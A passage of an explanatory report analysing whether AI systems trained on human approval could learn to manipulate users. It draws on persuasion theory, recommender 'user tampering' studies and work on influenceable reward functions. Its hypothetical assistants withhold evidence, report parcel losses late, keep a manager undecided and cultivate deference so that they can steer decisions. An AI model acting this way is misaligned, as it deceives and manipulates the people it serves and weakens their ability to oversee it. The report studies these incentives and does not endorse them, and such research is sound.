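In the two-period example, where the final decision is worth 1, the first point of movement from 0.70 toward ½ costs almost nothing today and reduces expected later costs by about 0.018. If one point of enthusiasm earned more than 0.018 today, the persuader would raise support instead. An assistant that collected a rating every day for a month would reach that total if each point earned 0.0006 per day. A very small reward for enthusiasm could therefore make the holding strategy unprofitable.

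Training can create such a reward even when people make only simple choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes the usual method, in which a reward model learns to give each answer a score R from people's comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b)))

An answer that people prefer 55% of the time leads by 0.20 in this score, while one they prefer 95% of the time leads by 2.94, almost fifteen times as much. So a system trained to maximize the score benefits from turning a narrow preference into a strong one.

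Some developers may ignore narrow preferences. The memory study found the "slightly better" judgments too inconsistent to use and fitted its own model to 291 clear preferences. In a system trained this way, a user's faint approval would not affect the reward.

Many assistants ask for permission from the same people who rate them. The two incentives would then compete, because doubts would make the final approval easier to influence, but the daily ratings would discourage the assistant from raising them.

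### Trust that covers every question

Both holding and lock-in work on one question at a time, whereas deference covers every question, including ones that nobody has raised yet.

As mentioned earlier, manipulation might turn a person into a fanatic or a yes-man. To create a fanatic, an AI system must first choose a goal for the person, and even a small change in the system's own aim might call for a different fanatic. A yes-man is useful for almost any aim. A system that is unsure of its future aims therefore has a reason to prefer the yes-man, and the same reason makes holding opinion near indifference attractive.

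Building trust also becomes more worthwhile as the number of decisions grows. In the lone persuader's example, even the best preparation has an expected cost of 0.124 per question, counting both the early move and a possible reversal. For ten similar but separate questions, the total is 1.24. If the assistant could get the manager to defer on all ten for less than that, it would do better to build trust than to manage the manager's doubts about each question separately.

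There is some evidence that people do hand over judgment in this way. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found users who asked it for permission to make basic decisions or told it that it knew better than they did. The researchers also looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and found severe cases of each kind in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings.

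In Oberman's model, building reliance lowered approval at first. If deference raises ratings immediately, a system could learn to encourage deference even with a short training horizon. But the rating data are observational, and the users who gave those ratings may already have wanted to defer.

People may also become less watchful without any manipulation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy. Growing trust could explain this, but so could improvements to the product. In a test by Anthropic, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even so, the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people may still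 be open to either answer on larger decisions, where a system might still gain by keeping them undecided.

The table lists the strategy that each condition favours, assuming that persuasion costs rise disproportionately with the size of the push.

| Condition | Strategy favoured |
|---|---|
| Uncertain aim, no rival, and no verdict due until the facts arrive | Holding, usually by moving only part of the way to the threshold |
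| An opposed rival moves next, and the majority already agrees with the persuader | Lock-in, if a large enough majority can deter the rival |
| An opposed rival moves next, and the majority disagrees with the persuader | A move to the threshold to win today's verdict, if the cost is low enough |
| Opposed rivals alternate, and persuasion is very cheap for both | A return to an even split |
| Known aim, secure majority and no rival | No action |
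| Judgments wobble, and a verdict is due every period | Holding to one side of the threshold |
| Judgments wobble, but no verdict is due until the facts arrive | Holding, slightly closer to the threshold |
| Reward rises with enthusiasm | A push toward stronger approval |
| Many separate decisions, and trust carries over between them | General deference |

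## Does persuasion theory predict indifference even without planning ahead?

Kunievsky's lone persuader keeps opinion near the threshold because it may later want the other verdict. Another branch of economics predicts indifference even when a persuader has only one decision to win and knows which verdict it wants, because a persuader who makes people surer than they need to be will win over fewer of them.

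### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the just verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

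If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If it reveals the whole truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. Let x be the chance that it incriminates an innocent defendant. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7x)

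Let x be the probability that the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant. An incriminated defendant is guilty with probability at least 0.5 as long as x is no more than 3/7. With x at 3/7, the investigation incriminates 60 defendants in every 100, of whom 30 are guilty and 30 innocent. The judge convicts all 60, although each is as likely to be innocent as guilty. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and the judge acquits them.

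A more convincing case would produce fewer convictions. Averaged over all possible results, the judge's belief after the investigation must equal the belief before it, a rule that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes plausibility. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. If an incriminating result raises the judge's belief to q, and any other result lowers it to zero, then

chance of conviction = 0.3 ÷ q

The chance of conviction is 60% when q is 0.5, 40% when q is 0.75 and 30% when q is 1. The prosecutor gains nothing from making the judge more confident than q, because a hesitant conviction counts as much as a firm one. Acquittals leave the judge certain that the defendant is innocent, because any guilty defendant among those acquitted could have helped to justify another conviction.

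Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that when a persuader gains from providing information, the persuader's best investigation leaves anyone who is still uncertain effectively indifferent between two actions. The figure is exactly 0.5 because the judge convicts when indifferent. If the judge acquitted instead, the prosecutor would aim slightly higher.

### A worker waiting for email

A judge decides once, but many persuaders deal with the same person repeatedly while the facts change. In *Beeps*, Ely (2017) studies a principal who watches a situation develop and sends messages to an agent along the way. In the main example, a worker stops to check for email once the probability that one has arrived exceeds a threshold. The employer can see the inbox, controls when the computer beeps, and wants the worker to keep working as long as possible.

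Suppose emails arrive at random, one an hour on average, and the worker's threshold is one half. The formulas in Ely's online appendix to *Beeps* (2016) then imply the following averages.

| Policy | Average time before the worker stops |
|---|---|
| No beeps | 42 minutes |
| A beep as soon as an email arrives | 60 minutes |
| A beep for each email with a probability of 79%, the best random policy | 70 minutes |
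| A beep 42 minutes after the first email arrives | 102 minutes |

Without beeps, the probability that an email has arrived within t hours is 1 − e^(−t), which reaches one half after 42 minutes. With immediate beeps, the worker knows the inbox is empty until the computer beeps, and stops as soon as the first email arrives.

The delayed beep combines the advantages of both policies. For the first 42 minutes the worker hears nothing and grows more suspicious that an email has arrived. After that, as long as there is no beep, the worker knows that no email had arrived up to 42 minutes ago but knows nothing about the time since. The chance that one arrived in those last 42 minutes is exactly one half, so the worker's belief stays at the threshold until the beep comes, when the worker becomes certain and stops.

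On average, the worker spends 60 of the 102 minutes exactly at the threshold. The employer keeps the worker there without ever wanting the opposite decision.

### Why the future can be ignored

The employer can produce the delayed beep without planning ahead, by revealing at each moment only the least that will keep the worker at the desk. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2014), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, call this the greedy policy. In their model, an adviser collects a fee whenever an investor invests, and market conditions change from one round to the next. Disclosing information may win an investment today, but it also reduces the adviser's information advantage in later rounds. The greedy policy discloses only as much as is needed to maximize the chance of investment today.

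Renault and colleagues prove that this policy is optimal when the market has only two states, for any starting belief and any degree of patience. When the investor is already willing to invest, the adviser loses nothing by keeping quiet, because it could disclose tomorrow anything it could disclose today. When the investor is unwilling, the adviser does what the prosecutor did and either raises the belief to the threshold or does not raise it at all.

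A short horizon would therefore not remove this kind of indifference. With the discount factor γ at zero, Kunievsky's persuader stops preparing for a change of aim. An equally short-sighted adviser would still bring an unwilling investor exactly to the threshold. It would differ from a patient adviser only when the investor was already willing, because it would then have no reason to save information for later.

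Renault and colleagues give a three-state counterexample to this result. Suppose an investor sees a 2% chance of a good market and a 98% chance of a bad one, and investing in the bad market loses as much as investing in the good one earns. The market tends to drift toward a third state, where investing loses about a hundredth as much. An adviser who persuades greedily today gets the investor to invest 4% of the time and otherwise convinces the investor that there is no chance of a gain. If the adviser instead says nothing for one round, half of the probability moves to the milder state, and the adviser can then get the investor to invest about half the time. Renault and colleagues describe the starting conditions as fairly extreme. In the class of markets they examine, where the state changes only through random shocks, the best policy eventually becomes greedy.

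Looking ahead also matters when people have more than two actions. *Markovian persuasion with two states* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a wine seller whose customers choose how many cases to buy. If customers think the wine is worse than its long-run average, the seller can still ignore the future. If they think it is better, their opinion will decline toward the average, and the seller sometimes gains by staying silent to slow the decline, even if this reduces today's sales.

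The listener may also look ahead. *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) states that this wouldn't change Ely's solution, but only because the worker has just two actions. In Ball's own model, the receiver chooses from a continuous range of actions, and the sender promises future information as a reward for choosing an action closer to what it wants. The sender's reports are late at first, but the delay shrinks and eventually disappears. This model has no decision threshold at which the sender could keep the receiver.

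### Economy and keeping options open

The prosecutor always wants a conviction, and the employer always wants the worker to continue. They leave people at the point of indifference because they persuade no more than necessary, so finding someone near indifference doesn't show that a system is keeping them there so it can sway them either way later.

A delivery assistant that always wanted the manager to stay with the new carrier could imitate the employer. Suppose the manager grows more suspicious each week without news of lost parcels, because some may have gone missing unnoticed. For months, the assistant could keep the manager on the verge of cancelling the contract by reporting losses two weeks late. An observer might mistake this for the holding strategy, even though the assistant never wants the manager to cancel.

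The two motives lead to different behaviour when a person already agrees with the persuader. A judge who starts with a belief of 0.8 will convict without further evidence, so the prosecutor doesn't try to change that belief. But Kunievsky's persuader spent resources to reduce its own majority. If someone disagrees, both motives can lead the persuader to move the person's belief toward the threshold, as happened when the majority opposed Kunievsky's persuader.

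Keeping people near indifference may also hold their attention, because a person torn between two actions has a lot to gain from the next piece of evidence. *Attention Capture* (2022) studies a designer who controls a flow of information and shows that a simple scheme can produce any achievable combination of choices and stopping times. That scheme's extreme beliefs are ones at which the person is either certain of the facts or indifferent between actions. A system rewarded for the length of a conversation might therefore leave people undecided, even if its reward did not depend on what they eventually chose.

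But a persuader who wants someone's attention can also have reason to push their belief past the threshold. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) considers a prosecutor who benefits from a long trial as well as from a conviction. Evidence that is just enough to convict is worth nothing to the jurors, so they have no reason to sit through a long trial to get it. The prosecutor has to offer them more information in return for waiting, so a belief just strong enough to convict is often no longer the best target.

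### A manager who reasons correctly

Kunievsky's model leaves out a problem that Bayes plausibility creates for the holding strategy. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the new carrier is the better choice. The manager will sign if that chance is above 50%, and at exactly 50% will do whatever the assistant wants. The assistant is equally likely to end up wanting a yes or a no, for reasons unrelated to which carrier is better for the manager. It can provide any honest evidence, now or on the last day, without penalty.

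If the assistant waits, it gets a yes for certain when it wants one. When it wants a no, the best evidence lowers the manager's belief to 50% with a probability of 0.6 and raises it to 100% otherwise. Its overall chance of getting the verdict it wants is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

With the manager at 50%, that chance would be 1. But the assistant cannot simply bring the manager down to 50%, because honest evidence must leave the average belief at 70%. If it provides the same evidence today, there is a 0.6 chance that the manager ends up at 50%, and a 0.4 chance that the manager becomes certain and will give only a yes. The overall chance of success is

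0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The assistant gains nothing by acting early. Evidence that might lower the manager's belief below 50% would leave the assistant worse off. For example, evidence that is equally likely to move the belief to 40% or 100% reduces the assistant's chance of success to 0.7.

This calculation isn't from the persuasion literature, but the same reasoning explains why the adviser in Renault and colleagues' model keeps quiet when the investor is willing. If the listener reasons correctly, a persuader that wants to keep its options open should withhold information. Steering the manager toward 50 makes sense only if the assistant can push the manager's beliefs in a chosen direction, or if it won't be able to provide enough evidence on the last day. Kunievsky's model allows the first, and its rising costs approximate the second.

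### Commitment and trust

Most of these results assume the persuader is committed to its rule for sending messages. The prosecutor cannot hide an inconvenient test result, and the worker knows the beep comes 42 minutes late. But the delivery assistant chooses its emails one at a time, and the manager may not know how it selects them. A model that behaves the same way with thousands of users comes closer to commitment, if those users can learn how it behaves.

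Commitment far into the future is less important. Koh and colleagues show that when a person makes a single irreversible decision at a time of their choosing, the persuader needs to commit only for an instant at a time. Ball's model likewise requires commitment within each period but, in the main case, not across periods.

If the persuader can't commit to future evidence and listening takes effort, persuasion can fail altogether. In the prosecutor example, the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, which is no better than acquitting everyone without an investigation. If paying attention took even a little effort, the judge would have a reason to ignore the investigation. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) models a similar problem with a salesperson and a customer. If the customer expects little useful information, they decide immediately. The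 salesperson then makes a last attempt at a quick sale that reveals very little, which confirms the customer's expectation. As the effort required becomes very small, other outcomes also become possible, from something close to the prosecutor's result to full disclosure.

The receiver must also reason correctly about what each message implies. If a manager took every favourable review at face value, Bayes plausibility would no longer hold, and the assistant could raise the manager's average belief as well as redistribute it. The assistant would then lose nothing by pushing the belief past the threshold, unless further persuasion took effort, so the argument from economy would no longer predict a belief at the threshold.

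The best policy also depends on the shape of the reward. The prosecutor stops at 0.5 because a conviction is all or nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the persuader does best by revealing everything if its payoff rises ever more steeply with the receiver's belief, and by revealing nothing if the payoff rises ever more slowly.

### Language models in persuasion games

Researchers have begun to train language models in games based on this theory. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had one model try to move another, the receiver, toward a given claim. They measured the receiver's position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. They trained a small Llama model with about 2,700 examples, rewarding it for moving the receiver's position. Its average gain over three rounds of conversation rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points against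 the receiver used in training. The training also helped against other receivers. Against a Mistral model, for example, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67 points. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points against the original receiver without this training.

The theory predicts that persuasion works best on people with intermediate beliefs. Cheng and You report larger gains when the receiver began with medium to high confidence in the claim, which only partly matches this prediction. Their receiver model also stayed fixed during training, so it couldn't learn to discount the sender's new habits, as a judge would learn to do.

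People don't always update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so a sender trained only against Bayesian receivers may be badly prepared to persuade them. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) compares training against Bayesian receivers with training against a mixture of receivers that departs from Bayes' rule in various ways. Training against the mixture made three small models more persuasive against almost every type of receiver, and all three outperformed GPT-5-mini.

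These experiments show that reinforcement learning can make a language model more persuasive, even with receivers that reason imperfectly, but not that it teaches a model to stop at the threshold. Cheng and You's sender received more reward for every step toward strong support, so it had no incentive to leave a receiver undecided. It was also given the claim to promote from the start and never had to prepare for promoting the opposite.

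## What have recommender systems been found to do to users' preferences?

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. Like the sender in Cheng and You's experiment, it usually has a fixed target, often another click. But it can influence the same people for years. Researchers were modelling that influence before chatbots became common.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book Human Compatible that a system that maximizes clicks may gain by making its users more predictable. He suggested that people with extreme political views are easier to predict.

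Suppose a feed has one left-wing source and one right-wing source, and a user clicks on left-wing posts with probability p and on right-wing posts with probability 1 − p. A recommender that knows p will show the source the user prefers, so its expected number of clicks per recommendation is

max(p, 1 − p)

This is 0.5 for a user at the midpoint and 0.9 for a user who strongly prefers either side. A click on either side earns the recommender the same reward, and the user never needs to switch sides. The midpoint is therefore the least valuable place for this recommender to leave a user, whereas in Kunievsky's model it is the most valuable place for a lone persuader to leave the public.

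Undecided users can still be easy to serve. A user who clicks on 75% of the posts from each source has no preference between them, but a recommender can show posts from either and usually get a click. Russell's argument holds only if moving people toward an extreme makes them click more.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) sets out the argument with a causal influence diagram, which shows how the parts of a decision problem affect one another. Squares stand for decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that its value depends on the arrow's source.

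A simple diagram of a recommender would include its record of recent clicks, its next recommendation and its reward, but not the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this gap with two students, Alice and Bob, who clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appeared in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

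They therefore add the user's interests, which the recommender never observes directly. Interests affect later clicks, and recommendations may affect interests, because what people read can change what they care about. This creates a path through the diagram:

recommendation → later interests → later clicks → later reward

A system has an instrumental control incentive over anything that lies on a causal path from its decision to its reward. If the user's interests lie on such a path, changing them could affect the reward, but the system may not be able to change them in a way that increases it. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable when the system can do so.

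A trained recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it chooses differently than it would have after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' interests. A recommender that could learn to exploit tampering may never do so, because training might not find the opportunity.

Neither definition specifies which preferences the user ends up with, so a recommender that kept someone undecided could be tampering just as much as one that made them a partisan. In the warehouse example, the corresponding path would run from the assistant's email to the manager's leaning, then to the signature and the speed of the parcels.

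### A simulated recommender that provokes partisans

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested whether a recommender would learn to tamper with users' preferences. Their simulated system makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. The five simulated users start with these probabilities of clicking on a post from each source.

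| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, and caps the probability at 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can harden people's positions, and they describe it as greatly simplified.

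The recommender's only inputs were how many posts it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each choice. They used a discount factor of 0.999, so later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones. They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each user.

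In the first quarter of each run with a left-wing user, the recommender showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them. It then returned to left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated partisan users who were not in its training data the same way.

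A separate calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. Suppose each opposing post multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on later left-wing posts by 1.1. Showing that user a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, but it raises the chance of a click on every later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.44. Total expected clicks increase if at least eight left-wing recommendations follow.

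The recommender mostly showed centrist posts to the centrist user. The hardening rule applied only to left-wing and right-wing users, so no sequence of posts could change the centrist's click probabilities, and no other approach would have improved the recommender's results.

The simulation therefore didn't test whether a recommender would keep an undecided user undecided. If the rule had let the centrist's click probability rise from 0.40 to 0.75, the recommender would presumably have provoked the centrist too. Testing the holding strategy would require users whose opinions can move both ways, and a recommender that is sometimes rewarded for a yes and sometimes for a no.

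Tampering also earned little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude policy that chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then kept recommending the most successful one. It earned a similar total, although it may have hardened some users' preferences by chance. The researchers consider it a safety concern that training repeatedly produced tampering when a less manipulative policy was almost as good.

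### Changing the audience

A recommender can also become more accurate by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied when a system would learn to do this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the system would learn it given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way.

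Their work suggests that a short horizon may not be enough to hide such an incentive. In one test, a system repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. With a discount factor of zero, the system should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did.

The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation became common in large groups. Copies that had cooperated in the previous round now scored higher, so selection favoured a habit that the training itself discouraged. Even without this selection, a system trained by Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

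A company might unintentionally create a similar selection process by training every version of a recommender on immediate clicks, then keeping the versions with the best monthly retention. The versions it keeps might influence users in ways that increase retention later, even though none was trained on long-term outcomes.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Selecting among 20 recommenders improved accuracy sooner and made the audience and its interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The simulation's rules caused these shifts, so the experiment tested only whether selection would speed them up or make them larger.

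The researchers tried to counter the effect by rotating the systems among copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. They note that the problem could arise wherever developers train systems on human feedback, including language models.

### Interests that drift by themselves

Interests may also become extreme without any planning by the recommender. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item, μ, rises by δ after a click and falls by δ if the user sees the item without clicking. The probability of a click is φ(μ) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−μ)), so the expected change each time the item appears is

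δ × (2φ(μ) − 1)

At μ = 0 the user is equally likely to click or not, and the expected change in interest is zero. If δ is positive, interest tends to rise from any point above zero and fall from any point below it, so a user who starts at zero is unlikely to stay there.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that keeps appearing eventually becomes extreme. They compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Interests became extreme fastest when the recommender had information on which items most strengthened the user's reactions, and slowest when it selected items at random.

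To keep this user undecided, a recommender would have to counteract any drift in their interest or stop showing the item. Interest changes only when the user sees the item, so withholding it would prevent drift, but it would also bring in no clicks. The drift depends on the assumption that clicking makes people more interested. If people tired of what they clicked on, δ would be negative and, under the same formula, their interest would move back toward the midpoint.

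In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021), Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook found a similar pattern in simulations. They assumed that people's tastes drift slightly toward recommendations that suit them and away from those that don't. The probability of liking an item moved toward 1 if it started above 0.5 and toward 0 if it started below. The effect was stronger when the recommender concentrated on its highest-scoring items.

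They also ran an experiment on a real video service, showing fewer videos with borderline nudity to people who regularly saw many of them. Engagement rose by 2%, so catering to an established preference was not the best way to keep these users engaged.

The results of these models follow from the assumption that people's interests reinforce themselves. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests its model's assumptions about behaviour in a controlled experiment. A second experiment supports the model's prediction that combining personalized rankings with a reward for engagement makes audiences more polarized and increases consumption of extreme content.

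### Experiments with people's feeds

Experiments with real users measure either which side people's views move toward or how strong those views are. A common measure of strength is affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other. The holding strategy would weaken views by moving people on both sides toward the middle.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) measured the strength of users' partisan feelings. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension that altered their feeds for a week. It moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down some users' feeds and added more of these posts to others.

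People who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Neither change to the feed had a detectable effect on reposts, likes or time spent on X. Rewarding a recommender for engagement would therefore have done little to favor either version, at least over one week.

A much larger experiment also found a small change in strength. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered desktop users' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the same election. The 9,386 participants either kept their usual feeds or received one of five alternatives, which promoted material such as constructive discussion, reliable news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

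Taken together, the alternative rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as they became slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own. Feeds can evidently move people a little toward the middle, but the researchers designed these rankings to do that.

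Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms' existing rankings don't always strike the best balance between social and commercial goals. Since outsiders could increase time on X with a fairly simple change, its ranking system had probably not learned every subtle way to influence users over the long term.

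Some effects on the strength of users' preferences appear immediately. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users felt worse about their political opponents, and better about their own side, after reading tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. It is unclear whether these feelings last.

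*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching to X's algorithmic feed moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction. In 2023, the researchers assigned 4,965 US users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 1,200 who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on questions about policy and current events than those who didn't switch. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Affective polarization did not change detectably.

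Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see in the chronological feed. This persistence resembles lock-in more than holding, although the experiment doesn't show that the political shift benefited the algorithm.

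Brief exposure to one-sided recommendations seems to have little effect on the direction or strength of users' preferences. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants chose from recommendations that were either evenly balanced or favoured the side of the previous video by three to one.

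The one-sided recommendations changed what people watched but generally didn't change their opinions. The exceptions were two small conservative shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, in one of the samples. Viewing sessions averaged 23 minutes, so the result doesn't rule out larger effects over months or years.

Surveys are important here because clicks can misrepresent people's preferences. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a recommender that underestimates someone's interest in a topic will rarely show them that topic, and so will collect little more data about that interest. A temporary change to the feed can correct the mistake. After the experiment ends, the recommender may keep showing the topic and the person may keep clicking on it, even though their tastes never changed. Micah Carroll and colleagues have worked on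 estimating genuine shifts in preferences.

### Finding people near a threshold

Marketers already look for people whose decisions could go either way. With uplift modelling, a company estimates how much difference a message would make to each customer:

uplift = P(buys if contacted) − P(buys if not contacted)

The company first contacts a random selection of customers and compares their purchases with everyone else's. It then fits a model that predicts the difference from what it knows about each customer, such as age or past orders. With these predictions, the company can avoid spending money on people who would buy anyway or would never buy, and avoid contacting people whom a message would put off, such as subscribers who had forgotten they were still paying.

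For example, suppose a customer buys a product if their leaning toward it is above 50 points that day. The leaning varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a message raises it by 10.

| Usual leaning | Chance of buying without a message | Chance of buying with a message | Uplift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 2 |
| 35 | 7% | 31% | 24 |
| 45 | 31% | 69% | 38 |
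| 55 | 69% | 93% | 24 |
| 70 | 98% | 99.9% | 2 |

A message makes the most difference to a customer just below the threshold for buying. Uplift modelling finds these customers but doesn't keep them undecided. The company always wants a sale, so it would prefer them to become loyal customers who buy without a discount.

The incentive would change if the system were rewarded for uplift. Suppose a retailer pays an advertising system for each additional sale its messages cause. A loyal customer would then bring in almost nothing, while someone who returned to 45 before every campaign would remain profitable. Over a long enough horizon, the system could gain by preventing customers from becoming loyal, even though it would never benefit from a refusal. This follows from the formula and does not describe what advertising systems actually do.

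### Signs of holding in the evidence

Average results could hide a system that moves people toward the middle. If a feed moved left-leaning users to the right and right-leaning users to the left by the same amount, their average opinion would not change. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives an example of an average concealing opposite patterns, from a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better well-being for some and worse for others.

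The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues provides some evidence that X's recommender system does not move users toward the political middle. Such a shift should usually narrow the gap in users' feelings toward the two parties, and that gap did not change detectably. This evidence is indirect because someone can be unsure about a policy and still strongly dislike the other party.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares posts in X users' algorithmic and chronological feeds. For left-leaning users, the algorithm increased right-leaning content by more than 22%. Taken alone, this could be an attempt to keep them near the middle, or to provoke them as the simulated recommender did.

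But under either strategy, the algorithm would also have shown right-leaning users more left-leaning content, and it showed them 17% less. A general tilt toward right-leaning posts explains the pattern better. The audit didn't measure whether the posts people saw changed their views.

None of these studies found a recommender keeping users near a decision threshold. The simulations did not reward this, and the field experiments were not designed to detect it. A feed can also show a different post more easily than it can change the user's preferences, whereas an AI system that needs permission for a particular action can't always make a different request instead.

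## Could training on human approval teach an AI to do this?

A system may never learn the holding strategy, even if it is the best one available. Training can teach it only if the system's actions change how a person judges later, and the reward from that later judgment reinforces those earlier actions.

### When the judge can change

Most alignment methods represent what a person wants with a single, fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

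M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person might be in. A state θ includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. T gives the probability of each next situation and cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. R_θ is the reward that a person in state θ assigns to what happens, so the same person can reward the same act differently at different times. In the warehouse example, θ would include the manager's leaning, and the assistant's emails would be actions that shift it.

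In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such material at first and rates it −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates it +100 from then on. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, and doing nothing earns zero. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step totals −100 over one step, zero over two and +100 over three, so it beats doing nothing once the interaction lasts at least three steps. If the interaction never ends, it beats doing nothing whenever the discount factor γ is above one half.

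Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, where the change from one to the other is predictable and permanent. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, an AI optimizing over a long enough horizon always gets more reward by causing the change. But a longer horizon can also remove an incentive, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which gets clicks now but loses readers' trust later.

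They say that a system influences a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Under this definition, keeping a manager at 50 counts as influence if the manager would otherwise have settled on an answer. Bob's example doesn't favour keeping him near indifference, though, because the AI knows from the start which version of Bob gives the higher ratings. Keeping him there would help only if which version rates higher depended on facts that emerged later.

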